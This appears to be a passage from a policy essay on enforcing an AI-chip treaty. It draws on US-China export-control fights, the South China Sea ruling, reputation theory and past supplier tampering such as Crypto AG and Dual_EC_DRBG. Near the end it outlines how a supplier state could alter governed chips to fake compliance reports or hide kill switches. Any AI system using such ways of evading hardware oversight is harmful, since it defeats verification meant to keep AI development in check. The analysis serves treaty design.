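Both sides cut their tariffs after talks in Geneva in May, but American officials soon accused China of holding back licences. Washington then restricted sales to China of chip-design software, aircraft-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. The two governments reached a settlement in London in June. Magnet shipments to the United States rose to 353 tonnes that month, and Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July. When the administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this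 was part of the deal over magnets.

The second round began when the United States tried to close a loophole. Foreign companies on the Entity List, an American blacklist, needed a licence to buy controlled goods, but their subsidiaries often did not. At the end of September, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

On 9 October China announced much wider controls. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a company outside China would need Chinese permission to export certain magnets, components and chip-making materials if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The ministry would normally refuse military users. It would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, which include every frontier AI chip, and on goods for research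 on AI with potential military uses. The notice resembled BIS's rules on foreign-made chips.

The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "any and all critical software", both from 1 November.

A third dispute was under way in the Netherlands over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Its chips are cheap and simple, and cars use them by the hundred. On 30 September the Dutch government took powers to block the company's decisions, citing serious failures of governance and the risk that Europe would lose the technology. Wingtech was already on the Entity List, so the new American rule also applied to Nexperia.

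China responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's chips. By the end of the month, Honda had halted production at a plant in Mexico because it could not finish cars without the chips, even though they cost very little.

Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms, which included resuming shipments from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The United States also dropped the threatened 100 per cent tariff, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). The Dutch government suspended its order over Nexperia in November.

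| Promise at Busan | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| China suspends its October 2025 controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China issues general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | The April 2025 licensing rule remains, and American officials complain about rare-earth supplies |
| China buys 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year | On course in September, according to the US Treasury Secretary |
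| The United States suspends the Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| The United States takes 10 points off its fentanyl tariffs | Courts have since ruled against tariffs under the emergency law it used |

The White House was too optimistic when it claimed that the general licences meant the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls dating back to 2023. The two governments mostly gave up measures they had announced in the previous few weeks, and both kept the power to bring them back.

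### When the truce came due

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension on 23 September, after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent said they had discussed whether they could do "a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also said China was falling short on a pledge to buy farm products other than soybeans.

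Each government then extended its own suspensions. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) put off the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027. On 9 November, China extended the suspension of its October controls until January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also held off on a 24 per cent tariff and on measures against 27 American companies, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026). On 24 November, it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

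Supplies were less reliable than these announcements suggest. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports that magnet exports to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August, 13 per cent below a year earlier and 20 per cent below July. In September some Chinese companies were refusing American orders for fear of trouble with Beijing, according to Smith's *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (2026). After the Washington summit that month, the White House said it was still working to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

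The United States did not show restraint either. On 15 November, six days after China's extension, BIS announced its new rule on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen summit that week brought no new agreement on rare earths.

The threat of losing rare earths therefore did not stop Washington from tightening its chip rules, and Beijing did not end the truce in response. Both governments seem to be reserving a full cut-off for something worse than a tighter rule. It is hard to know in advance whether either would consider a few thousand altered chips serious enough.

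### Could the same threat deter tampering?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how an international body could catch attacks on flexHEGs. They assume for this analysis that governments can deter any attack they can detect "through various forms of retaliation". Supply-chain leverage is an obvious candidate, because neither the United States nor China needs anyone's vote to use it or has to prove its case to a court first.

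It also works quickly. Ford's plant closed within two months of the April controls, whereas Russia kept its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council for more than five years after the Salisbury poisoning. The potential losses are also large. The IEA estimates that full application of China's October controls would put about $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies.

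But a threat deters only if the other side can avoid the penalty by behaving well. The United States has already used much of its leverage over chips. ASML has never been allowed to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and Nvidia has stopped shipping even the older chips that Washington had licensed. A Chinese official deciding whether to tamper would have little access to chips left to lose. To use chips as a deterrent, Washington would first have to sell China more of them, under an agreement that ended the sales after a violation. Many in Congress would object.

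China has more left to withhold than the United States, since most of its rare-earth trade continues. For now, supply-chain threats would probably restrain the United States more than China, although Washington could still cut off software, aircraft parts and access to American consumers.

### A penalty that is hard to aim

If inspectors found 500 altered chips in an American data centre and China responded by stopping all magnet exports, it would close car plants over a violation that might involve one company. Americans might reasonably doubt that China would go so far, especially as its own magnet makers would lose their customers. A government that expected to get away with small violations could commit a series of them.

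Licensing makes a narrower response possible. The October notice distinguished between military users, advanced chip factories and everyone else, so the ministry could in principle refuse only the suppliers of a particular chip maker. But magnets pass through many companies before they reach a finished machine, so the ministry would have to rely on foreign buyers to declare where each one was going.

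The target of an export cut may also not recognize it as a penalty. When shipments fell in August 2026, an American official could not easily tell whether Beijing had ordered a cut, exporters were nervous or customers had bought less. If China wanted the United States to restore altered chips, it would have to say so publicly and resume exports once inspectors confirmed the repair. A treaty could require both steps and list which goods a party may withhold for which violations.

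Allies would suffer whatever the list contained. Suzuki and Honda, both Japanese companies, had nothing to do with American tariffs or Dutch company law. Japan is in difficulty again. EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026) reports that Japanese officials and traders warned in October that a shortage of yttrium could disrupt car, defence and chip production within months. The officials had asked the United States to help persuade Beijing to relax its controls. An ally in that position would be more likely to urge Washington to settle a tampering dispute than to pursue it.

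American retaliation has the same problem. To cut China off from chip-making equipment, the United States needs Dutch and Japanese companies to give up sales, and their governments may want to see the evidence for themselves. That would slow the response, but it might also be a useful check on false accusations.

### How long the leverage would last

Governments that lose access to a material look for it elsewhere. Japan did so after 2010, when Chinese rare-earth shipments stopped for about two months during a dispute over a fishing boat. It invested in Lynas, an Australian producer, and over the following decade reduced China's share of its supply from about 90 per cent to about 60. The current worry about yttrium suggests that this progress was uneven.

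The 2025 dispute set off a larger effort to replace Chinese supplies. The Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Rich countries committed around $65 billion of public money to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure, according to SCI's *Critical minerals supply chain worries go from risk to reality*. In June 2026 the G7 agreed that by 2030 no outside country should supply more than 60 per cent of its members' rare earths and magnets. BOFIT also reports that China added MP Materials and another American producer to its export control list that month, which may make it harder for the two companies to replace Chinese supplies.

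Rare-earth refining became only slightly less concentrated in 2025, because of new American projects and more output from Malaysia, according to the IEA. Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms* reports the agency's estimate that meeting demand from outside China will take $60 billion over ten years, and that existing plants would cover only a quarter of the refined material needed. Equipment is another obstacle, as the IEA finds that refiners of the purest gallium, which some specialised chips need, depend on one or two equipment suppliers.

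American chip controls have had a similar effect in China, which has invested heavily in its own chip industry. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet made a working chip. Both kinds of leverage will probably last for several more years, but a treaty meant to govern AI for decades could not depend on them.

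A government planning to cheat could also stockpile rare earths, which is quicker than building refineries. SCI reports that rare earths make up less than 1 per cent of a car's value and that tripling their price would add only 0.1 per cent to its cost. The United States could therefore afford a large reserve of magnets before altering any chips. Chips are less suited to stockpiling because they cost far more and soon become outdated. Inspectors might treat an unexplained build-up of magnets or chips as a warning, though governments now have many innocent reasons to hold reserves.

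### When the violator has leverage too

I think the most serious objection to relying on this leverage is that the accused country can also use it to escape punishment. If the United States cut off software sales after finding altered chips in China, Beijing could stop magnet exports until Washington backed down, without having to show that the accusation was false.

The Affiliates Rule is close to a real example. BIS wrote it to stop blacklisted companies from buying controlled goods through subsidiaries, so it was an enforcement measure. China announced its October controls less than two weeks later, and within about a month the United States had agreed to suspend the rule, which remains suspended. Nobody claimed that the subsidiaries could now be trusted not to buy controlled goods for their blacklisted owners. Rare earths may not be the only reason for the suspension, because Washington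 got other things from the Busan deal.

The H20 decision fits the same pattern, if Lutnick was right that it was part of the bargain over magnets. The United States could also protect itself this way, by threatening Chinese banks or exporters if Beijing tried to punish American tampering.

Mutual dependence may still discourage the largest violations, because both governments know that an open confrontation would hurt them both. They would probably treat a smaller violation as one more issue to bargain over, alongside soybeans, tariffs and port fees.

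A treaty could instead deliberately create a narrower dependence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that where two blocs distrust each other, each could make its own security processor for every flexHEG, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. They propose this to guard against hidden flaws, but it would also mean neither bloc could build new governed chips without parts from the other. If one bloc were found to have tampered with its chips, the other could stop delivering processors without closing car plants.

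That penalty would fall on the right industry, but it would affect only future chips, since those already installed would keep running. It would also give each bloc a new way to blackmail the other. The treaty would need to guarantee deliveries unless inspectors had confirmed a violation. It would also need to let each side hold a few months' supply of the other's parts, so that a false accusation could not halt production immediately.

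## China and the South China Sea ruling: what exposure costs a great power

The Philippines has nothing like rare earths or advanced chips to withhold from China. It won an international ruling against China in July 2016, but no court or council could enforce the ruling. China risked losing only other governments' trust by ignoring it. Ten years later, that loss looks real but small, and much of it would probably have happened without the ruling.

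### A ruling nobody could enforce

China claims historic rights to the waters inside a nine-dash line on its maps, which encloses most of the South China Sea. In January 2013 the Philippines challenged this claim under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which both countries have joined. UNCLOS gives a coastal state the sole right to the fish, oil and gas within 200 nautical miles of its shore, an area called its exclusive economic zone.

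China refused to take part. It argued that the case was really about who owned the islands, which UNCLOS does not cover, and that it and the Philippines had already agreed to negotiate. The arbitrators could continue without China, but they had to satisfy themselves that the Philippine claims were well founded. They appointed their own experts and searched British and French archives for old surveys of the reefs.

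The five arbitrators ruled unanimously on 12 July 2016. Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016) sets out their main findings:

- China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources inside the nine-dash line.
- None of the Spratly Islands, which several countries claim, is enough of an island to have its own exclusive economic zone.
- China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building artificial islands in the Philippine zone.
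- Chinese ships had created a serious risk of collision by blocking Philippine vessels.
- While the case was running, China's construction had destroyed evidence of what the reefs were like in their natural state.

The arbitrators did not decide who owned any island. They also found they could not judge a stand-off at Second Thomas Shoal, where Philippine marines live on a grounded ship, because it involved military activities. A chip treaty with a similar exclusion for military activities could prevent its judges from hearing the most important cases.

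China called the award "null and void". The Philippines could not take the award to the Security Council, as Nicaragua did with its judgment, because that procedure covers only judgments of the International Court of Justice. The *Arbitration Support Tracker* from AMTI, a maritime research programme in Washington, calls international pressure "the only enforcement mechanism".

At first the Philippines put very little pressure on China. Rodrigo Duterte had become president twelve days before the award, and he wanted Chinese loans and investment. *The South China Sea Arbitration* (Phan and Nguyen, 2017) says the government initially hailed the award as a milestone but then dismissed it as "a piece of paper". In October 2016 China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, where the arbitrators had said they had a right to fish. But this came just after Duterte had visited Beijing,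 and China never said it was complying.

### Ten years at sea

China stopped building large islands around 2017, but by then it had finished its main bases in the Spratlys. In October 2025 it began dredging at Antelope Reef in the Paracels, which Vietnam also claims. CSIS's *Come Hague or High Seas* estimates that island-building had destroyed about 3,170 acres of coral reef by 2016 and has now destroyed about 6,224.

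Encounters with Philippine ships have become more violent. In June 2024 Chinese coast guard crews rammed and boarded Philippine navy boats near Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* concedes that China "plainly did not" comply and that dangerous confrontations have become routine. It argues that the award still matters because it set a legal standard for judging later conduct.

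The claims that governments file offer some evidence for this. Fulcrum's *Still Legally Relevant* notes that Malaysia in 2019 and Vietnam in 2024 claimed areas of seabed on the apparent assumption that small features in the Paracels generate no large zones. That extends the arbitrators' reasoning to islands they never considered. The article also finds that China changed its behaviour in 2024, when it drew baselines, the lines from which a state measures its zones, around Scarborough Shoal alone instead of around a whole group of features. But China announced these baselines two days after the Philippines wrote the award into its own law, so they may simply have been retaliation.

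### Who took sides

AMTI has counted governments' public positions since before the ruling.

| Date | Said the award was binding or should be respected | Welcomed it without calling for compliance | Rejected it or the tribunal's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ruling | 41 | Not counted | 31 |
| One month after | 7 | 33 | 6 |
| January 2025 | 27 | 17 | 8 |

Both sides lost most of their open supporters once there was a ruling to enforce. Governments had risked little by supporting arbitration in principle, but telling China to obey could endanger trade or loans. The eight governments that rejected the award include Taiwan, according to GMA News. Taiwan had its own reason to reject it, since it controls the largest of the Spratly Islands and the ruling denied that island an exclusive economic zone.

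Over the next six years, only Britain and Germany moved from welcoming the award to calling for compliance. Then 18 governments did so between November 2022 and October 2024. AMTI links the change to the war in Ukraine and to a more active Philippine policy. Ferdinand Marcos Jr. replaced Duterte in June 2022 and soon began publicising Chinese harassment. The evidence against China's legal claim was the same as in 2016, but the Philippines now wanted help and Europeans had a new reason to worry about powerful neighbours.

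On the award's tenth anniversary, 14 governments, including the United States, Japan and the Philippines, called it "final, legally binding, and definitive", according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on the 10th anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea* (2026). The United States' support for the award is awkward because it has never joined UNCLOS. China's foreign ministry replied that it "does not accept any means of third party dispute settlement", according to Cabalza's *PH, allies affirm arbitral ruling in joint statement*.

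None of the ten other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed, although Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei also have disputes with China in the South China Sea. These governments would benefit most from the award, but they also risk the most by offending China, which trades more with ASEAN than with any other partner. Malaysia and Vietnam can use the arbitrators' reasoning in a technical filing without endorsing the award by name.

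China has also offered another forum for the issue through talks with ASEAN on a code of conduct for the sea. A Malaysian scholar published by China's state broadcaster writes that China sought to "dilute the impact of the arbitration" through these talks (CRI's *Lessons from the South China Sea Arbitration and the Way Forward* (2026)). ASEAN first took up the idea of a code in 1992.

### How much was due to the ruling?

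The most serious consequence for China has been military. In 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases. Cabalza reports that Canada has signed an agreement that lets its troops train in the Philippines, that Britain is negotiating one, and that Australia expected in July to sign a new defence arrangement this year. France's ambassador told a conference on the ruling that defending international law requires power.

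These ties probably owe more to the conduct of Chinese ships than to the award. The American promise to defend the Philippines dates from 1951, and the new agreements came mostly after 2022, at least six years after the award, as the confrontations were getting worse. India also drew closer to the United States after its soldiers fought Chinese troops on their disputed border in 2020, though no tribunal had ruled on that border. The award did give the Philippines' partners a shared legal position, which made their support easier to explain.

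Some Chinese writers accept that the ruling had large effects but think those effects were bad. *Rules and Disarray*, an assessment from Nanjing University, argues that the ruling left less room for diplomacy. The Duterte years are evidence against this, because his government mostly set the ruling aside, yet about 200 Chinese vessels gathered at a reef inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone in 2021.

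Elections suggest that the ruling alone did China little harm. In August 2020 the members of UNCLOS elected a Chinese diplomat as a judge on the treaty's tribunal, although Washington had urged them not to. Russia, by contrast, has lost every election for the OPCW's Executive Council since 2023. A better test will come in January 2027, when members of a new treaty on the high seas choose where to base its secretariat. China has offered the city of Xiamen and generous funding, against bids from Belgium and Chile. The winner needs two thirds of the vote, and the ballot is secret, so small states can vote against China without it finding out. CSIS urges them to consider China's environmental record.

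### Why a broken promise may cost so little

*Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) gives the standard account of why governments should care about their reputations. A state known for keeping its word can get more in negotiations, because others will concede more in return for a promise they believe. Breaking a treaty lowers the value of the state's next promise, but only if others learn something new from the breach. Guzman uses a simple model to show when they do.

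Suppose that complying with a treaty requires a state to give something up, such as access to a fishing ground. Other governments expect a state with a good reputation to comply if the sacrifice is smaller than some amount, X. They expect a state with a bad reputation to comply only if the sacrifice is below a smaller amount, Y. A state with a good reputation therefore damages it by breaking a promise when the sacrifice is less than X, while a state with a bad reputation can improve it by keeping a promise when the sacrifice is more than Y. If the sacrifice is greater than X, other governments expect even a reliable state to cheat, so cheating doesn't hurt its reputation.

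China had said for three years that it would ignore the ruling, and the United States had earlier ignored a ruling that Nicaragua won against it. China's defiance probably surprised few governments, which may be why so few reacted.

The model is discouraging for chips because, if altered chips could give a government a decisive military lead, the temptation to cheat might be well above X. Other governments would then learn little from catching that government cheating. Guzman accepts that such pressures overwhelm the law more often in national security than in trade. But governments that expected cheating would also be unlikely to sign a treaty that relied on trust, so a state with a bad reputation might not get an agreement.

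Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that a state has just one reputation, because the same government often keeps some treaties much better than others. Complying becomes harder or easier for reasons particular to each treaty, such as vague wording or a recession, and a government gives up first on the agreements it values least. A breach should therefore make other states more suspicious only about agreements that face similar pressures and that the violator values no more than the one it broke.

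Their example is a teenager who has looked after your house reliably for years and then fails to build you a website. You would stop trusting him with computers but still let him feed your pets.

This helps large states in particular. If China cheats the Philippines, the European Union learns little about whether China would cheat the EU, whose trade China values far more. In 2020 the EU joined China in the WTO's substitute appeals system, four years after China had rejected the arbitrators' ruling in the South China Sea case. Downs and Jones also distinguish damage to a state's reputation from pressure on it. A government that restricts trade over a human rights violation usually wants to force a change, and doesn't think the violator has become a worse trading partner.

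Guzman replies that separate reputations can make some treaties stronger. If a state's reputation in trade depends only on its conduct in trade, each trade violation damages that reputation more. A government would have a reason to protect its record under a chip treaty if it wanted many later agreements on AI, but not if it saw the treaty as its last concession.

Rachel Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, asks whose reputation a violation damages. States last for centuries, but a government deciding whether to cheat may expect to leave office in two years, and its successors will bear most of the harm. Other countries know this too, and if they blame the violation on one president, the next can easily repair the damage. The damage lasts if they blame the constitution or the voters instead, but then no single president can do much about it, so each has less reason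 to try.

The same leader has governed China since before the Philippines filed its case, so by Brewster's argument, the damage to China's reputation should last longer than it would for a country that changes governments. But the Philippines changed presidents. One brought the case, the next shelved it and the third revived it, so a violator may only have to wait for a friendlier government in the accusing country.

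Brewster's other objection applies directly to a chip treaty. In Guzman's account, states penalize a violator by excluding it from future agreements, but some agreements can't work without the violator. Expelling a large polluter from a climate treaty harms the climate, and excluding the United States or China from chip inspections would leave most of the world's AI computing unchecked. Members would probably offer such a violator easier terms to keep it in the treaty.

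A violation can make a state look dangerous as well as unreliable, the kind of consequence that *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* adds to the usual list. Rivals who caught a government secretly altering chips would wonder what it was training and might speed up their own military programmes. That could hurt the government more than losing the next treaty, though it would also make everyone less safe.

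### Do audiences punish violators?

In surveys, people react to broken rules, but not very strongly. Chaudoin (2012) asked Americans about a hypothetical breach of a trade agreement, to separate dislike of broken promises from dislike of the policy itself. People with firm views on trade mostly stuck to them, while others judged the breach more harshly when they heard about the agreement.

Strezhnev, Simmons and Kim (2020), in *Rulers or Rules*, ran experiments in the United States, Australia and India on public support for restricting the entry of refugees. Telling people that a restriction broke international law modestly reduced their support, even when they heard that political leaders favoured it. Public opposition to tampering with AI chips would be harder to raise, because leaders could say that it protected the country, and few voters would know what a governed chip was. The experiments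 also measure how voters judge their own government, and that judgment matters less in China.

Evidence on how governments treat foreign violators is mixed. In *The Cost of Shame* (2009), James Lebovic and Erik Voeten found that when the UN's human rights commission condemned a country, the World Bank and other international lenders cut their lending to it substantially, but aid from individual governments did not fall. Great powers hardly depend on World Bank loans, so losing those loans would not hurt them much.

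### How governments blunt exposure

Accused governments also try to change what people think happened. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe two stages, using torture allegations against Sweden and Israel as examples. First the government denies the act or calls it an accident. Then it tries to persuade people that the violation won't matter in future, either by playing it down or by promising again to follow the rules. In *Strategies of Contestation* (2022), Morse and Pratt add that a government may be protecting its image as moral, competent, law-abiding or loyal to its own people. A leader who admits breaking a treaty to keep the country safe gives up the image of being law-abiding to protect the image of being loyal.

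Their later experiments, in *Smoke and Mirrors* (2026), tested such messages on the American public and on diplomats from around the world, with similar results in both groups. International organisations could counter some of what governments said, but had more difficulty when a government claimed special circumstances or disputed what the law meant.

China has relied on the second of these defences, disputing the arbitrators' authority. Hong (2026), in *South China Sea Arbitration at 10*, still calls the award "deeply contested". China also attacked the panel because a Japanese judge had appointed four of its five members. He did so only because China had refused to choose an arbitrator or help select the others. States negotiating a chip treaty should expect the same tactic and appoint its panels in advance, so that an accused state cannot boycott the selection and then complain about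 the result.

Simple denial may work less well when the facts are obvious. *Denying the Obvious* cites a survey experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, who found that whether an attacker acknowledged an easily traced attack made no significant difference to people's willingness to escalate. A government caught with altered chips would do better to admit the alteration and blame a contractor.

### Would exposed tampering cost more?

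Exposure is more likely to hurt a violator when the evidence is clear, people trust its source, and the violator's partners have alternatives. The South China Sea case met only the first condition well. Satellites photographed the artificial islands, but China had rejected the panel from the start, and its neighbours could not leave the region or easily replace Chinese trade.

An altered chip could be even clearer evidence than an artificial island, if inspectors can show that it no longer matches its approved design. Laboratories in several countries could examine it and publish the same result. The chip would provide much less evidence of who ordered the change, and an accused government would focus its excuses on that question unless the treaty held it responsible for every governed chip on its territory.

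Trust in the inspectors would depend on choices made years before any accusation. China never accepted the arbitrators' authority over it in this case. A government that had helped choose the inspectors, approved their methods and accepted their earlier findings against others would surely still try to call them biased, but would find it harder to do so.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. A country that buys most of its AI chips from American companies, or has built its data centres around Chinese ones, cannot switch quickly and may prefer to say nothing, as ASEAN governments have. Some foreign customers left American technology companies after the 2013 surveillance disclosures, when other suppliers were available. Governments that want the risk of exposure to deter tampering therefore have a reason to keep a second source of chips, even if it costs more.

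## Supplier states caught tampering, and who would design governed chips

States whose companies make governed chips are the best placed to tamper with them. Governments have exploited their position as suppliers before by selling rigged cipher machines, promoting a suspect encryption standard and opening shipments of network equipment on their way to customers. After journalists exposed these operations, companies lost business, but the governments responsible faced very few consequences.

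### Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor, founded Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952 to sell encryption machines. American codebreakers could not easily break his first Swiss model, and he had promised to consider their interests. According to Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair*, Crypto then began selling strong machines to Switzerland, Sweden and the NATO countries and weak ones to everyone else. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for $8.5 million. The two agencies could now instruct its engineers directly, and they read messages from more than 100 countries.

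An internal CIA history called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century", according to the Washington Post investigation carried by the Daily Herald. The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, but the CIA did not sell the company's assets until 2018, The Daily Beast reported.

Some people and governments knew or suspected that the machines were rigged long before the public did. In the 1970s a Crypto engineer told Swiss army officers about the rigging, but an official inquiry produced no result. Iran grew suspicious, and in 1992 it arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. Délégation des Commissions de gestion's *Affaire Crypto AG* (2020), a Swiss parliamentary report, found that Swiss intelligence had known since late 1993 that foreign services owned the company. The agency used this knowledge to decode messages itself. American, German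 and Swiss media published the whole story in February 2020, as DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts.

The United States refused to comment. The countries it had spied on said even less because, as Swissinfo points out, complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence. A government that had filled its data centres with altered chips might keep quiet for the same reason, so a chip treaty should require inspectors to publish their findings whether or not the victim complains.

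The consequences fell instead on a Crypto employee and the companies that had taken over its business. Crypto fired Bühler when he came home from prison. In 2020 Switzerland suspended the companies' general export licences, although the parliamentary report found no legal grounds for doing so, and one of the companies announced more than 80 job cuts. Swiss prosecutors dropped a criminal case over Crypto's export applications that December, partly because Swiss intelligence had been involved.

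The Délégation des Commissions de gestion advised Switzerland never to buy encryption from foreign suppliers. It argued that officials can check and influence a design only when the supplier develops and makes the product in Switzerland. Very few countries could follow that advice with AI chips.

### A suspect standard

Encryption depends on random numbers, and an eavesdropper who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 the American standards agency, NIST, approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. The generator used two fixed constants, and nobody had convincingly explained where they came from.

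The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that a hidden number might link the constants. Anyone who knew that number could use a short stretch of the generator's output to calculate its internal state and predict its later output. The researchers could not tell whether anyone knew it. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. The NSA has never confirmed the story, and Aarne and Petrie describe it as speculation.

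Others can also exploit a deliberate weakness. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG. Outside researchers worked out that intruders had replaced one of the algorithm's constants with their own, which let them decrypt customers' traffic.

In this case the NSA did lose some influence. When it proposed two new encryption methods as international standards, experts from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, suspected that it knew how to break them. In 2018 the standards body dropped both from the standard under discussion, although no one had shown that either was faulty.

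### Opened parcels and lost sales

In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA document that described how the agency's staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign customers, installed surveillance devices in them, then repacked them and sent them on. A photograph showed staff opening a box from Cisco, the American network company. Cisco said it had not taken part, and its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama. The company later offered to ship sensitive customers' equipment to addresses with no connection to them.

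Cisco's orders had already fallen by 18 per cent in China, 25 per cent in Brazil and 30 per cent in Russia in the quarter ending October 2013, a few months after Snowden's first disclosures. Chambers acknowledged that the disclosures had hurt sales in China, but demand in these countries was weakening anyway.

In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud companies would together lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. An analyst at Forrester, a market research company, included other computing services and put the possible loss at up to $180 billion. The larger forecast now looks far too high. European cloud providers' share of their own market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022, mostly because Amazon, Microsoft and Google grew faster.

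Foreign governments changed some of their policies:

- China's central government had 60 Cisco products on its approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014.
- Germany decided in 2014 to end a government contract with the American telecoms company Verizon.
- Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in December 2013, a contract worth $4.5 billion. Officials said the spying had counted against Boeing, though price and access to technology mattered too.
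- The EU's highest court struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States in 2015.

Most of these costs fell on companies that may not have known what the NSA was doing. The theories of reputation discussed earlier assume instead that the violator suffers for what others learn about it. The pressure did have some effect on the government, as Obama extended some privacy protections to foreigners in 2014.

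### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20, a chip the United States had just allowed Nvidia to sell to China again (Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025)). The regulator worried that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

The statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* offers thin evidence. It cites American lawmakers who wanted location tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that tracking and remote shutdown were "already mature". Neither point shows that the H20 had these functions. The lawmakers' proposals were real, however. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) mentions Representative Bill Foster's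 plan for a law requiring Nvidia to build tracking into its chips.

Nvidia denied the accusation. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued that nobody should put such controls into chips. It compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993 that gave officials a way to recover the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people wanted to buy it. Nvidia had sales to protect, and a company can speak only for what it knows. Cisco, for example, could truthfully deny tampering with its routers while the NSA was opening the boxes and tampering with them.

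By 12 August, Chinese authorities had told a range of companies to avoid the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Nvidia's H20 sales fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter ending that April to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so security fears probably explain only part of the fall.

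An unproven accusation thus harmed Nvidia far more than proof of the Crypto AG operation harmed the United States. China had its own chip industry to promote and was willing to confront an American supplier. Most of Crypto's former customers had little to gain from a public quarrel about messages they had sent decades earlier.

The dispute is a bad sign for governed chips, because the regulator objected to the location checks and remote limits they would use. Publishing the details would not be enough to reassure China if only American companies designed the controls and only American officials could use them. The Chinese government would have less reason to call the same controls a back door if it had helped design the chip, could inspect the chip's code and held one of the keys.

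### How a supplier could cheat at the factory

A state whose companies make governed chips could cheat in two ways. It could build chips for its own data centres that report permitted work while running forbidden training. It could also add a hidden function to the chips it exports to spy on other countries' computing or shut it down.

How many altered chips a state would need depends on its aim. Aarne and Petrie think that secretly training a large model would take a great many, while running or adjusting a forbidden model might take only a few. Stealing a powerful model from a protected system might take just one.

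The flaw could come from almost anywhere in the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart discuss a data centre where inspectors would re-run part of a country's declared work to check it. That centre would also need trustworthy chips, and they list Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies that would have to be free of suspicion. They think it might take years of collaboration before both sides trusted the equipment.

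Many recent AI chips already support confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's operator while the chip processes it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) says this is good enough to begin checking commercial models, but notes that companies did not design it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

### Three ways to share the design

Aarne and Petrie propose several ways to design a flexHEG that rival countries could trust.

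*Open review* is the quickest option. An international body would take an existing design, publish it and make the designers justify each choice. Commercial designs are a poor fit, because their makers rush them to market and tie them to other proprietary parts. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, whose security chip designs anyone can inspect, would be easier to check.

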